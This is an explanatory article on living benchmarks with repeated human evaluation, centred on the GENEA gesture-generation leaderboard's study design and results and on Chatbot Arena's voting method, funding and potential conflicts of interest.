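# Living benchmarks with repeated human evaluation in machine learning

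## What a living benchmark with repeated human evaluation is

A living benchmark with repeated human evaluation is a public ranking of machine-learning systems that stays open to new entrants, changes its test material over time, and relies on human judgment. The format suits tasks that have no single right answer but where researchers and users still want to know which system is best. One example is speech-driven gesture animation, in which a program takes a recording of someone talking and produces hand and body movements for a 3D character. Two people telling the same story will gesture differently without either being wrong. Chatbots are another example, since a request for a wedding speech has many good replies.

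A benchmark is a standard task with agreed material and an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. The material is the test set, which developers are supposed to keep out of training. A single input from it, such as a speech clip or a prompt, is a test item. A leaderboard is the published table of results. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmark datasets as, ideally, proxies for real-world tasks, so that a better score means progress on the task itself.

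Most benchmarks use an automatic metric, a formula that a program applies to the outputs. For exam questions, it can be a count of correct answers. For gestures, the most common metric is the Fréchet Gesture Distance, which compares the statistics of generated motion with those of recorded human motion after a neural network has encoded both. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, object that research groups often train their own encoding network, so their scores can't be compared, and that experiments testing gesture metrics against human opinion found no strong correlation. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, describe a similar problem in machine translation. Scores such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, tracked human judgment well at first,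 but less well once developers optimised for them and systems became more powerful.

In human evaluation, people judge a model's outputs. Researchers usually find the judges by crowdsourcing, which means recruiting many people online for short tasks, as volunteers or for pay. A judge can rate each output on a scale, such as one to five, or make a pairwise comparison by saying which of two outputs is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise comparison because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. On its website, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, a visitor types a prompt and reads replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The GENEA Leaderboard, a benchmark for gesture animation, instead pays recruited participants to watch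 pairs of short videos.

### Three conditions

A living benchmark with repeated human evaluation has three defining features. First, teams may submit a system whenever it is ready, which is called rolling submission. Second, as new systems arrive, the maintainers, who run the benchmark, repeat the human study under a fixed protocol. Each repetition is a round with its own systems, test items and participants. Third, the test data and tasks change over time. The term "living benchmark" covers rolling submission and the changing data, while "recurring human evaluation" refers to the repeated human studies.

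Arena meets all of these criteria almost by design. Votes come in every day, so there are no clear breaks between rounds, and visitors continue to judge older models as new ones are added. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier (2026)*, a study of Arena's votes, points out that a large and changing public judges the same models repeatedly over many months. Visitors write their own prompts, which keeps the test data fresh, and the site has added tasks such as image generation and web development to plain chat.

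The rounds are easier to see at GENEA. For *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) collected over 16,000 votes on six models and on recordings of real people. The supplement to the paper's published version (2026) adds a seventh model and new votes on the earlier ones, for 20,000 votes in all. Both sets of results use the same collection of recorded speech and movement, BEAT2. According to *About the Leaderboard*, GENEA plans to change the dataset as better recordings become available, but has not yet done so.

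### Neighbouring formats

| Format | When systems enter | Who or what scores them | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set | At any time | Usually a program | Fixed |
| Automatically scored benchmark with refreshed questions | At any time | A program | Renewed regularly |
| Single user study | When its authors write a paper | People, once | The authors' own choice |
| Annual challenge | By a common deadline | Often people, in one joint study | Often new each year |
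| Living benchmark with recurring human evaluation | At any time | People, again as systems arrive | Changing over time |

Static test sets dominate because they are cheap and reproducible, advantages that Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. But their questions are mostly closed, unlike those people ask in practice, and once public they can end up in training data, which is called contamination. Fresh questions address contamination without requiring judges. Weekly programming contests already supply such questions, and Park, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving-Leaderboard (SIL)*, proposed going further, with a ranking that a program recalculates every 24 hours on that day's data and a final standing every quarter. The scheme involves no human judging, so it works where a program can recognise a good output, which programs cannot do for gestures and open-ended conversation.

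Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by where the questions come from (a fixed set or a live source) and how answers are scored (against a known answer or by human preference). Arena combines live questions with human preference. Their scheme doesn't include the evaluation schedule, which distinguishes a living benchmark from a challenge, a one-off or annual competition that language researchers also call a shared task.

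The GENEA Challenges of 2020, 2022 and 2023 show the strengths of the challenge format. The organisers gave every team the same speech and motion data and six to eight weeks to build a system, then rendered all the results on the same character and had one large crowd of participants evaluate them. The 2023 challenge had 14 systems and 1,223 participants. Because the conditions were the same for every team, *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023) could attribute differences in results to the methods alone, which is impossible when comparing separate papers. But Nagy and colleagues, several of whom had organised the challenges, wrote in their 2024 proposal that the entries were mainly models developed under severe time pressure, and that the requirement to publish at the host conference may have kept other teams away.

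Search-engine researchers use a similar term, "living lab", for a different method. The organisers of a living lab place experimental systems inside a working website and log what its users do, as Philipp Schaer explains in the seminar report *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023). The users don't state a judgment, so researchers infer from their clicks which system served them better.

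### Two hard cases

Suppose a leaderboard accepts new systems all year but relies on a single human evaluation from two years ago. The old systems keep their ratings, and a new one gets an automatic score or a rating that its own authors collected. Because the human evaluation is not repeated, the old and new scores are not comparable. People's judgments can depend strongly on which other systems they see and how widely those systems vary in quality, a point that Nagy and colleagues take from research on rating studies. For example, a movement that looks fine beside worse ones may look stiff beside better ones. If the old study used pairwise comparisons, no comparisons link the new system to the ranked ones.

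Archives are still useful. Later gesture papers reused material from the 2020 challenge as a point of comparison, so the researchers didn't have to rebuild other people's systems. Living benchmarks also contain old judgments. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that Arena may retire models from its battles, after which they collect no further votes there. Arena still counts as a living benchmark because new models are compared with models that visitors are judging at the same time.

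In an annual challenge with new data every year, people judge the systems afresh each time and teams can't cheat by using last year's test items, but a team that finishes a month after the deadline has to wait for the next edition. This difference from a living benchmark seems to be one of degree, since a challenge with monthly deadlines would be nearly indistinguishable from rolling submission. GENEA planned user studies several times a year, with results a few weeks after submission. The more important difference is whether results accumulate. The organisers of a challenge find the best of one year's entrants, whereas the maintainers of a living benchmark have to place each new system among those from earlier rounds. Nagy and colleagues write that the results of the GENEA Challenges form "isolated user studies rather than a continuously growing benchmark".

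GENIE, a leaderboard for generated text, comes closer to the definition but doesn't meet it. It accepted submissions on a rolling basis and paid crowd workers to judge each one, but its datasets were fixed. Khashabi and colleagues avoided changing the data because they thought it would not support controlled comparison of models across time. The definition requires the data to change, so any benchmark that meets it has this difficulty.

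### The missing comparisons in gesture research

Separate user studies could in principle produce a ranking without a living benchmark if enough of their comparisons overlapped. If one paper compares system A with B and another compares B with C, a reader can roughly work out how A compares with C. To check whether this happens in gesture research, Nagy and colleagues searched the titles of papers at five leading computer-vision and graphics conferences (CVPR, ICCV, ECCV, SIGGRAPH and SIGGRAPH Asia) from 2023 to 2025 and kept the 26 whose models produce 3D body gestures. These models form 325 possible pairs. Human evaluations had compared 19 of the pairs directly, just under 6 per cent, and 10 of those 19 included a weak baseline that had come with a dataset. In about 57 more pairs, both models had been compared with the same third model. The remaining pairs, more than three-quarters of the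 total, had neither a direct comparison nor an indirect one of this kind.

They had reported similar results in their 2024 proposal, from an earlier survey of 24 papers from 2022 onwards. There were 19 direct comparisons among 276 pairs, and most of the shared baselines dated from 2021 or before.

As Nagy and colleagues say, nobody needs all 325 comparisons. A connected network would be enough, but linking 26 models takes at least 25 comparisons, so 19 are too few whichever models they compare. Baselines from outside the survey and the recordings of real people that many of the studies include could supply more links. Those links hold only if the studies they connect measured the same thing in the same way, and mostly they did not.

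Authors asked participants different questions. Some asked which motion was more natural, and others asked which was smoother, more realistic or more human-like, though a smooth movement is not necessarily believable. Some asked whether gestures fit the speech in rhythm, others whether they fit in meaning or style, and in six papers the question was about fit in general.

The characters on screen also differed between studies. Participants watched stick figures in one, a bare grey body in another, and a detailed avatar in a third. Realistic rendering makes differences between systems easier to see, so two systems that look equal as stick figures may look different on a more realistic character. Readers can therefore infer little from a near-tie in one study about the size of the gap in the next.

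Papers also use different response scales. One reports mean scores out of five, another the share of pairs that a system won, and another a ranking of several videos at once. HoloGest, which describes a gesture model later included in the GENEA benchmark, reports an average of 4.47 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 4.61 for real motion. ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture instead report that participants preferred their models' output to real motion 43 to 47 per cent of the time. All three models sound close to human, but readers can't tell from these numbers which is closest.

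Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the studies use the same scale. DiffuseStyleGesture reports a score of about 4.1 out of 5 for its system, level with real motion at 4.2. In the HoloGest study, also on a five-point scale, the same system scored 3.70 and real motion 4.61. The gap between the system and real motion grew from about 0.1 points to 0.9. Different participants, different competing systems or a poorly adapted copy of the system could each explain the change, and we cannot tell which from the published scores.

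Running the rival systems again in a new study often fails as a remedy in gesture research, because the papers use many different datasets (the two most popular, BEAT and BEAT2, each appear in seven of the 26) and a model retrained by someone else on new data can perform worse than the original. GENEA therefore asked the original authors to prepare their own entries.

The survey covers only a few conferences and finds papers by their titles, and the people who conducted it also run the leaderboard they recommend. However, the count is easy to check, and the shortage is too large for a few overlooked papers to change the conclusion. The survey strongly supports a common protocol with the same question, character and scale for everyone, though a challenge would provide that too. The argument for continuous entry is that challenges seldom attracted systems from the major vision and graphics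 conferences. Changing the data has a separate justification, that tests become less useful over time, which mattered more to the makers of Arena. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that launched the site, presented its stream of new prompts as an answer to contamination.

### From the GENEA Challenges to Arena

Leaderboards with human judges existed by 2019, including HYPE for generated images and ChatEval for chatbots. The first GENEA Challenge followed in 2020, and *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021) calls it the first step towards benchmarking gesture systems jointly on one dataset and one avatar. In 2021, GENIE introduced rolling entry for human-judged text generation, and it ranked about 50 submissions from ten research groups. Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 under LMSYS, which, according to *The Leaderboard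 Illusion* (2025), grew out of a collaboration between UC Berkeley and four other universities. It had around 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena (2026) now reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million users a month. When the GENEA organisers announced their leaderboard in 2024, they adopted Arena's rating method and open entry but kept the recruited participants and controlled conditions of their own challenges. GENEA describes the leaderboard as a cross between Arena and its challenges.

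## One round from start to finish: the GENEA Leaderboard

ConvoFusion, one of the six models in GENEA's first results, is a useful example because it did well on one of GENEA's two measures and no better than chance on the other. The measures are realism, which is how much the movement looks like a real person's, and fit to speech, which is whether the movement matches the words and rhythm the viewer hears.

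### From model to video

The ConvoFusion team had developed their model on another dataset, so they began by retraining it. GENEA lets teams train on the official training part of BEAT2 and on any other data publicly available for research, but never on the test recordings. The team also rebuilt parts of the model to suit BEAT2's file format, which describes a body's shape and the rotation of its joints.

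The team then ran the model on the English test recordings. These are longer than the clips that participants eventually see, so ConvoFusion generates movement in ten-second pieces, using the last second of each piece as the start of the next. Models of this kind are partly random and produce different movement from the same recording on every run, so teams generate five samples per recording. Teams send motion files rather than finished videos, and the maintainers cut the clips. In the 2024 plan by Nagy and colleagues, the maintainers also choose one of the five samples at random for each clip, which stops a team from showing only its best moments.

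One entry, AMUSE, needed an exception because it can generate only ten seconds at a time. Its team sent separate clips that matched the test segments, and blended two pieces together for any segment longer than ten seconds.

The maintainers use the same 108 test segments for every system. Each segment is one or more complete sentences and lasts 7 to 12 seconds. Nagy and colleagues chose that length by watching clips from all the speakers. In shorter clips the speaker often made no gesture, and longer clips were hard to watch closely to the end. They drew the sentences at random, then removed those in which the original recording flickered or an arm passed through the body. Without this filtering, participants would mark down the recordings of real people for obvious faults, and the models would look closer to human than they are.

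The maintainers then render all the motion on one type of 3D character in a plain room, seen roughly from where a listener would stand. BEAT2 has no eye movements and its lip movements are inaccurate, so a white mask covers the character's face. The picture stops at about the knees, because participants easily notice sliding feet and might judge those instead of the gestures. As a result, the benchmark doesn't penalize models for animating legs badly.

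### Recruiting and checking participants

GENEA recruits its judges through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Judges must live in one of six English-speaking countries and have English as their first language. The realism study had 336 participants and the study of fit to speech had 311, though some people may have taken part in both. Each participant was paid £5.25 to watch 25 pairs of videos, which took about 25 minutes.

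Four attention checks, spread through the session, catch people who click without watching. A few seconds into a video, a line of text appears with the answer the participant must choose. In the study with sound, two of the checks use a synthetic voice instead, so a participant who has muted the audio will miss them. Nagy and colleagues exclude from their analysis anyone who fails even one check. They refuse payment only after a second failure, because Prolific does not allow them to refuse it after one.

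Such checks can remove a good share of the participants. In the first GENEA Challenge, 40 of the 165 people in the study with sound failed at least one, according to *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data*. But the checks detect only inattention. The harder problem proved to be that participants can pay full attention, pass all four checks and still judge something other than what they were asked to judge.

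### Judging realism without sound

In the realism study, participants watch two silent videos side by side. The videos show the output of two systems, or the output of one system and motion capture, which is a real person's recorded movement. Participants are asked, "In which video does the character gesture more like a real person?" They can answer that either side is clearly or slightly better, or that the two are equal. Unless they choose a tie, they also tick reasons, such as the smoothness of the motion or visible glitches.

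A clear preference counts as two wins, a slight preference as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side. The maintainers use these results to calculate a Bradley–Terry rating for each system, which predicts how often it would beat any other.

All three GENEA Challenges had also muted their realism studies. Research on animated faces had shown that a speech track can influence how people rate the movement. Without sound, participants can't rate a gesture higher because it coincides with the right word. But whether a movement looks natural depends partly on what the person is saying, and a sweeping gesture that looks fine in silence could look absurd during a casual remark. Nagy and colleagues accept that viewers don't really perceive realism and fit separately, but they measure them separately because developers often try to improve one or the other.

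### Why GENEA mismatches speech and movement

Fit to speech is harder to isolate, since participants have to see the movement to judge whether it fits. The first GENEA Challenge, in 2020, asked them to rate it directly. Sixteen teams signed up and five finished. Participants rated the five entries and two older systems from 0 to 100, first for realism on silent video and then, in a separate study, for how appropriate the gestures were for the speech.

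As a control in the second study, the organisers played the recorded actor's real movement with speech from a different moment, so the gestures had nothing to do with the words. This mismatched motion got a median rating of 56, and real movement with its own speech got 81. The best synthetic system got 50, although it had generated its gestures for the speech participants heard.

The 25-point gap between the two versions of the real movement means that participants could detect how well motion fitted the speech. But they also seem to have rated motion higher for looking human, despite instructions to disregard motion quality. Researchers who later re-analysed the ratings found a correlation of more than 0.5 between how realistic motion looked and how well people thought it fitted the speech. Another possible explanation is that the actor's gestures often did suit his other sentences, since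 he was talking freely and many everyday gestures are not tied to particular words. Researchers could not separate these two explanations with the 2020 design.

How energetic a speaker looks may also distract raters. In an experiment by Saund and Marsella, which Nagy and colleagues describe, participants watched silent clips of real gestures with a written transcript and rated how well the gestures matched its meaning. The correct gestures were rated no higher than randomly chosen ones, and the ratings closely followed how energetic the speaker looked.

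From 2022, the challenges therefore used the control as the test itself, a method called mismatching. Participants watched two videos with the same speech and with movement from the same system. The system had generated one video's movement for that speech and the other's for a different clip. Participants chose the video in which speech and movement matched better. If a system's movement doesn't depend on the speech, they should choose the matched video about half the time, however good the movement looks.

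In *The GENEA Challenge 2023*, Kucherenko, Nagy and colleagues (2023) let participants say how strongly they preferred one video, because the three answers available in 2022 had left wide margins of error. After ties were split, the best system's matched motion won 62 per cent of the time. Most systems were only slightly above chance, and all were far behind real motion. On realism, by contrast, two entries came close to motion capture, and one 2022 entry had received a higher median rating than motion capture.

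The 2023 challenge also tested whether a character reacts to its conversation partner. Teams generated a listener's movement twice, once from the real partner's speech and movement and once from another person's, while the listener's own audio stayed the same. Participants watched both versions beside the real partner and chose the one that suited the interaction better. Three of the 14 systems did better than chance. Two did worse than chance, including the one that had scored highest for how well the character's movement fit its own speech.

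| Study | Recordings | Systems | Clips | Participants | How people judged fit to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENEA Challenge 2020 | Trinity | 7 | 40 | 250 | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| GENEA Challenge 2022 | Talking With Hands | 11 | 48 | 822 | Same speech, different motion; three answers |
| GENEA Challenge 2023 | Talking With Hands | 14 | 70 | 1,223 | Same speech, different motion; five answers |
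| GENEA Leaderboard, first results | BEAT2 | 6 | 108 | 647 | Same motion, different speech; five answers |

In this form of mismatching, the two videos came from the same system but showed different movements, so one could still look better regardless of the speech. A later analysis found that such differences explained a significant part of people's choices. For the leaderboard, Nagy and colleagues therefore keep the movement fixed and swap the audio. A participant sees the same ConvoFusion clip twice, once with the sentence that ConvoFusion received as input and once with another sentence in the same voice, and is asked, "In which video do the character's movements fit the speech better?" The pictures are identical, so participants can't prefer one video because it looks better. Some sentences might be more appealing than others, so each appears equally often as the right audio and as the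 wrong one.

The score is the weighted share of votes for the correct pairing, and 50 per cent is chance. As in the realism study, clear preferences count twice as much as slight ones. One clear vote for the correct pairing and one slight vote against it would give 67 per cent, so the score can differ from the percentage of people who chose correctly.

Few gesture researchers outside the challenges have adopted the method. None of the 26 papers in the survey by Nagy and colleagues used mismatching or controlled for realism in another way. Direct questions remain in use. For *GestureFAR* (2026), which presents a gesture model that works in real time as speech arrives, 20 participants rated videos from three systems on realness, synchrony with the speech and smoothness. GestureFAR came first on all three qualities. It may well be the best system in every respect, but the same result could arise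 if participants gave the best-looking movement high marks for everything.

### Six models, two different rankings

The table shows the first results, from 2025. The realism column gives the share of comparisons with motion capture that each model is expected to win, calculated from its rating. The last column gives the results on fit that each model's developers had published earlier.

| System | Realism: expected wins against motion capture | Fit to speech (chance = 50%) | Authors' earlier result on fit |
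|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | – | 74% | – |
| ConvoFusion | 46% | about 50% | 2.97 out of 5; real motion 3.53 |
| RAG-Gesture | 44% | about 50% | Preferred to real motion 44.6% of the time |
| HoloGest | 43% | 60% | 4.47 out of 5; real motion 4.61 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 41% | 57% | Semantic score of 0.41; real motion 0.37 |
| AMUSE | 14% | about 50% | Won 35% and lost 52% against real motion |
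| DiffuseStyleGesture | 8% | 60% | About 4.1 out of 5; real motion 4.2 |

Four of the models came close to motion capture in realism, with expected win rates of 41 to 46 per cent. Nagy and colleagues conclude that realism on BEAT2 is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models. AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture were so far behind that the maintainers stopped collecting comparisons for them early.

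The ranking changed when participants judged how well the gestures fit the speech. DiffuseStyleGesture rose from last place to tie for first, while ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture, the two most realistic models, scored no better than chance. Participants found ConvoFusion's gestures as suitable for a random sentence as for the one they were generated from. This reversal is good evidence that the two studies measure different things, because DiffuseStyleGesture could hardly have tied for first if participants had still been rewarding good-looking movement.

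By Nagy and colleagues' count, five of the six models had been reported to match speech about as well as real people's motion or better. They attribute the gap between those reports and the leaderboard's results to the older studies' failure to control for realism. That is the most likely explanation overall, but the gap is larger for some models than for others. Of the three models that scored near chance, RAG-Gesture had the strongest published claim. The AMUSE paper had already reported losing to real motion more often than winning, and ConvoFusion's published score was more than half a point below real motion on a five-point scale. The HoloGest paper had reported a clear lead over DiffuseStyleGesture, but that lead disappeared once realism was controlled for.

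Some entries also differed from the published systems. Semantic Gesticulator's main feature is a component that uses a large language model to find gestures that suit the meaning of the words. Nagy and colleagues report that its team removed this component for the benchmark and submitted only the underlying gesture generator. Its score of 57 per cent therefore cannot refute the original claim about meaning, which concerned the full system. DiffuseStyleGesture's team had to convert its output to the BEAT2 format in a way that may have made it look worse, so its last place in realism may partly reflect the conversion. GENEA's policy of asking the original teams to adapt their models reduces such problems but doesn't remove them.

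The reasons participants ticked help interpret the scores. In the realism study, participants chose "unrealistic motion" disproportionately often for AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture, which suggests that visible glitches put people off. No single reason stood out for the other four models. Surprisingly, motion capture had no apparent advantage in "recognisable gestures". Either the models have become good at producing such gestures, or participants did not understand the option as the researchers meant it.

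### A seventh model

Nagy and colleagues added one model in 2026, Seamless, from Meta. It matched motion capture on both measures. Its realism rating was 1,112, against 1,118 for motion capture, a gap so small that votes between the two should split almost evenly. On fit to speech it scored 75 per cent, against 74 for motion capture. The margins of error overlap on both measures, so these small differences are not evidence that either is better.

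This overturned one of the main conclusions of the first results. Nagy and colleagues had written that fit to speech was far from solved, and on this test a model now did as well as real people. Seamless also shows that synthetic gestures can score as high as real movement. After the first six models, it was still possible that people could recognise the right audio only for real movement.

The reason Seamless did so much better is less clear. Its developers had trained it on their own large collection of recorded conversations, Seamless Interaction, and ran it on the BEAT2 test recordings without training it on BEAT2. The HoloGest team had removed or retrained the parts of their model that relied on outside data, to be fair to the other entrants. The benchmark compares complete systems, so it cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of better training data.

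Gestures that match motion capture also aren't necessarily perfect. Nagy and colleagues point out that BEAT2's recordings contain errors and that some of its actors gesture more expressively, and more in keeping with their speech, than others. The score for real motion reflects these particular recordings, shown on a masked character without visible feet, so better recordings could raise it.

### What mismatching cannot show

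Nagy and colleagues themselves raise the case of a system whose gestures suit any sentence. Participants would find the gestures equally fitting with the right and the wrong audio, so the system would score about 50 per cent, the same as one whose gestures suit nothing. Mismatching measures how specific a gesture is to its sentence, which is only part of how well it fits.

Real gestures can also be partly vague but acceptable with different speech. Even motion capture scored only 74 per cent, and human movement contains several rhythms at once, so it can seem in time with speech that the person never heard. A chance score for ConvoFusion could therefore mean that its gestures look wrong with the speech, or that they are vague but acceptable. To find out which, researchers would have to compare its videos with another system's with the sound on, and realism would then influence the judgements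 again. That influence should be smaller between two systems that look equally realistic on silent video, such as ConvoFusion and HoloGest, but GENEA's protocol doesn't include this kind of comparison. It also doesn't show which animation people would prefer overall with the sound on.

The single score combines timing and meaning. When participants gave reasons for their choice, they ticked rhythm and timing far more often than content. RAG-Gesture retrieves examples of meaningful gestures, but gained no measurable benefit from doing so. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the retrieved gestures may not have suited the speech, that the model may have blurred them, or that the test clips offered too few opportunities for such gestures. The last explanation looks weaker because, by their own count, about 59 per cent of the segments contain at least one gesture that BEAT2 labels as meaningful.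 But participants can still choose by rhythm when a clip contains such a gesture.

*Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) describes a study in which participants rate separately whether gestures come at the right moments and whether they match the content, each on a seven-star scale. Some of the attention checks test whether participants know what the speaker has just said, so they have to follow the words. However, because these are direct ratings, good-looking movement could raise both. For future work, Nagy and colleagues suggest a mismatching study that would target meaning by using only clips with meaningful gestures.

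Neither approach tests whether gestures help a listener. Kucherenko and colleagues note that better communication is a major reason for animating speaking characters, and that it is unclear whether loosely matched gestures contribute to it. In their 2024 proposal, Nagy and colleagues call such a test the long-term goal for evaluation. They argue that it requires new recordings of speakers with a definite purpose, so that a study can check whether the character's gestures achieve that purpose.

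## Who maintains the benchmark, and who pays

Eight people organise the GENEA Leaderboard, and three academics advise them on strategy and method. GENEA's *Who are we?* lists the organisers' affiliations as universities in Sweden, Germany and Vietnam, the South Korean research institute ETRI, and companies including the games publisher Electronic Arts and the animation firm Motorica. The organisers share the work with the teams whose models they rank. The table combines the division of labour that Nagy and colleagues proposed in 2024 with details from GENEA's website.

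| Task | Who does it | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the dataset and test clips | Maintainers | Favours models that handle this material well |
| Adapting a model and generating its motion | Entrants | A poor adaptation lowers the model's results |
| Describing the model in a technical report | Entrants | None directly |
| Screening entries | Maintainers | Determines which models appear |
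| Rendering the videos | Maintainers | Hides some faults and exposes others |
| Recruiting and paying judges | Maintainers | Determines whose opinions count |
| Analysing the votes | Maintainers | Sets the weight of each answer |
| Publishing results, videos and votes | Maintainers | Lets other people check the ranking |
| Changing the data, tasks and rules | Maintainers | Can reorder all the systems |

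### Which tasks give power over the ranking

The choice of question probably matters most. DiffuseStyleGesture came last in realism but tied for first in fit to speech, so maintainers who ran only one of the two studies could have made it look like either the worst system or one of the best.

The choice of test segments has a smaller effect. Nagy and colleagues took four segments from most speakers in BEAT2 but eight each from Scott and Wayne, because their motion capture was better. These two speakers therefore supply 16 of the 108 segments, which gives a slight advantage to a model that gestures well in their style. The reason for the choice is sound, but another team could reasonably have weighted every speaker equally.

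The analysis can also change which system wins. Suppose 40 out of 100 participants clearly prefer system A, 50 slightly prefer system B, and 10 see no difference. More people prefer B, but A wins by 85 points to 55 under GENEA's scoring, which counts a clear preference twice and splits ties. Both methods are valid, since the first measures how many people prefer a system and GENEA's also measures how strongly they prefer it.

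Rendering entries and paying participants require less judgment. Once the maintainers have set the character, the camera and the pay, both tasks are routine, and the maintainers have been writing software to automate them.

GENEA's maintainers limit their own power by promising to release all the submitted motion, the participants' answers and the scripts for running the studies. An outsider can then recalculate the ratings with different weights, or show other clips to other people. Testing the models on another dataset would be harder, because the original teams would have to run them again.

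In 2024, GENEA's maintainers planned to publish the start and end times of the test clips so that others could reproduce the study. On its website, GENEA instead promises to keep the times private, so that teams can't polish just those few seconds. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but entrants then have to trust the maintainers' selection.

### What GENEA's votes cost

GENEA is free to enter. It has academic funding "for a period of time", and its organizers warn that they may not be able to evaluate every system if many are submitted. Its budget is therefore one reason for screening entries.

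The votes themselves are cheap. Participants earn £5.25 for about 25 votes, or about £0.21 per vote. In total, the 647 participants in the first two studies earned roughly £3,400 for just over 16,000 votes and spent about 270 hours on the task.

The full cost is higher than £3,400 because that figure excludes Prolific's fees and GENEA has to pay for some votes that it then discards. The figure also leaves out the work of selecting clips, corresponding with teams, checking their files and analysing the results. A month of a research engineer's time would probably cost more than paying all the participants.

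Adding one model costs less than starting from scratch. When the maintainers added Seamless in 2026, they collected about 4,000 new votes, which would cost £840 at the same rate. Some of those votes were on earlier systems, so the new model accounted for only part of the total.

The work in the two studies also grows differently as systems are added. In the test of fit to speech, participants compare a system only with itself, so each new entry adds a fixed amount of work. The first results used about 1,100 votes, costing some £230, for each of the six models and for motion capture. In the realism study, a new system has to be compared with others, so the number of possible pairs rises from 21 with six models and motion capture to 210 with 20 models and motion capture. The maintainers don't need votes on every pair, but they have to decide which comparisons are worth paying for.

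### GENIE and automated studies

Khashabi and colleagues tried to automate most of this work. Their leaderboard, GENIE, covered translation, summarisation, question answering and commonsense reasoning. Developers uploaded their systems' outputs, and software posted them as paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then averaged the workers' ratings and updated the leaderboard. It posted tasks only on weekdays at 10 a.m. Pacific time, to avoid differences such as those between weekday and weekend workers.

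People still had to write the instructions for each new task, help entrants and settle disputes. Khashabi and colleagues argue that maintainers should never fully automate support or dispute resolution.

Judging a submission cost about $600 for tasks with short outputs, such as single translated sentences, and about $350 for tasks with longer ones. Workers judged 800 short outputs or 300 longer ones per submission, so one judgment cost about $0.75 for a short output and $1.17 for a longer one. The workers earned more than $15 an hour.

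These sample sizes were a compromise between cost and precision. The standard error, a measure of how far a score is likely to be off by chance, was below 1.77 percentage points with 800 judgments and below 2.89 with 300. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving it takes four times as many. For a translation system, that would mean going from 800 judgments to 3,200 and from $600 to about $2,400. Distinguishing two systems of similar quality therefore costs far more than distinguishing a good system from a bad one.

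The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, hosted GENIE. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge grants from the US defence research agency DARPA and the Israeli science ministry, but don't say who paid for individual evaluations. At $350 to $600 each, the roughly 50 submissions they report would have cost $17,500 to $30,000 in total. An institute can afford that, but the total grows with every submission, so a popular leaderboard of this kind needs continuing grants or a limit on submissions. It is unclear whether GENIE still accepts submissions.

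### Arena's customers

At GENEA's rate, Arena's 82 million votes would have cost about £17 million. Arena gives its voters free use of the models instead of paying them, so someone else has to pay to run the models.

Investors were the first to fund Arena. It became a company in April 2025, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). It raised $100 million the following month and another $150 million in January 2026. The University of California's investment fund co-led both rounds.

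In September 2025 the company began selling a service called AI Evaluations. Customers receive a detailed analysis of a model's strengths and weaknesses based on feedback from Arena's visitors, with traceable examples and a contractual guarantee of service. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the buyers are AI developers and other businesses. Some customers therefore make the models that Arena ranks.

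In June 2026, Arena's *$100M in eight months* announced that annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Annualized revenue is recent income projected over a full year, so Arena had not necessarily earned that much. The investment research firm Sacra says Arena's charges depend on how many votes, prompts and model comparisons a customer orders. This makes the projection less secure than it would be for a subscription business.

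Design Arena has the same source of income as Arena. Its money comes mainly from leading AI developers, who pay for private evaluations, data on people's preferences, and benchmarking on the day they launch a model. The company launched its first product in July 2025 with eight models and about 3,000 users. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue had reached $60 million a year later.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

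The argument against taking money from the developers one ranks starts from the fact that a high rank can help a developer attract users and business customers. Developers spend money on launch-day benchmarking, which suggests that they care how a new model compares with its rivals.

The maintainer depends on developers for income. Sacra infers from Arena's rapid growth that a few AI developers and large businesses supplied much of its early revenue. If so, losing one of them could hurt Arena's finances. Because customers pay by volume, a dissatisfied one could also cut its spending quickly.

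A maintainer could quietly help a customer because it decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard as suspicious, and when to publish a rating. When two leading models are only a few points apart, a small adjustment could reverse their order, and readers would see only the final ranking.

If all of this is right, Arena has a motive and an opportunity to favour its customers. That isn't evidence that it has done so, but it means readers need more than the company's assurance that it hasn't.

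Arena has given that assurance several times. When it was still called LMArena, it promised a neutral platform "without exclusivity" and wrote that commercial sustainability should never come "at the cost of community trust". In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In the announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role.

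Arena publishes its ranking code, so anyone who has the votes can check the calculation. But the code doesn't show how Arena chose which models to pair or which votes to collect, and Arena has much of its discretion in those choices. Critics can hold Arena to its public rules, although Arena wrote them and can change them. Arena also evaluates publicly released models for free, so a developer doesn't have to be a customer to be ranked.

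Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that the public leaderboard is the company's main asset, so the company needs customers to trust it. A ranking that people believed to be for sale would be worth little to any customer. This gives Arena a strong reason to avoid blatant favouritism, but a weaker reason to avoid small favours, because they damage its reputation only if someone discovers them.

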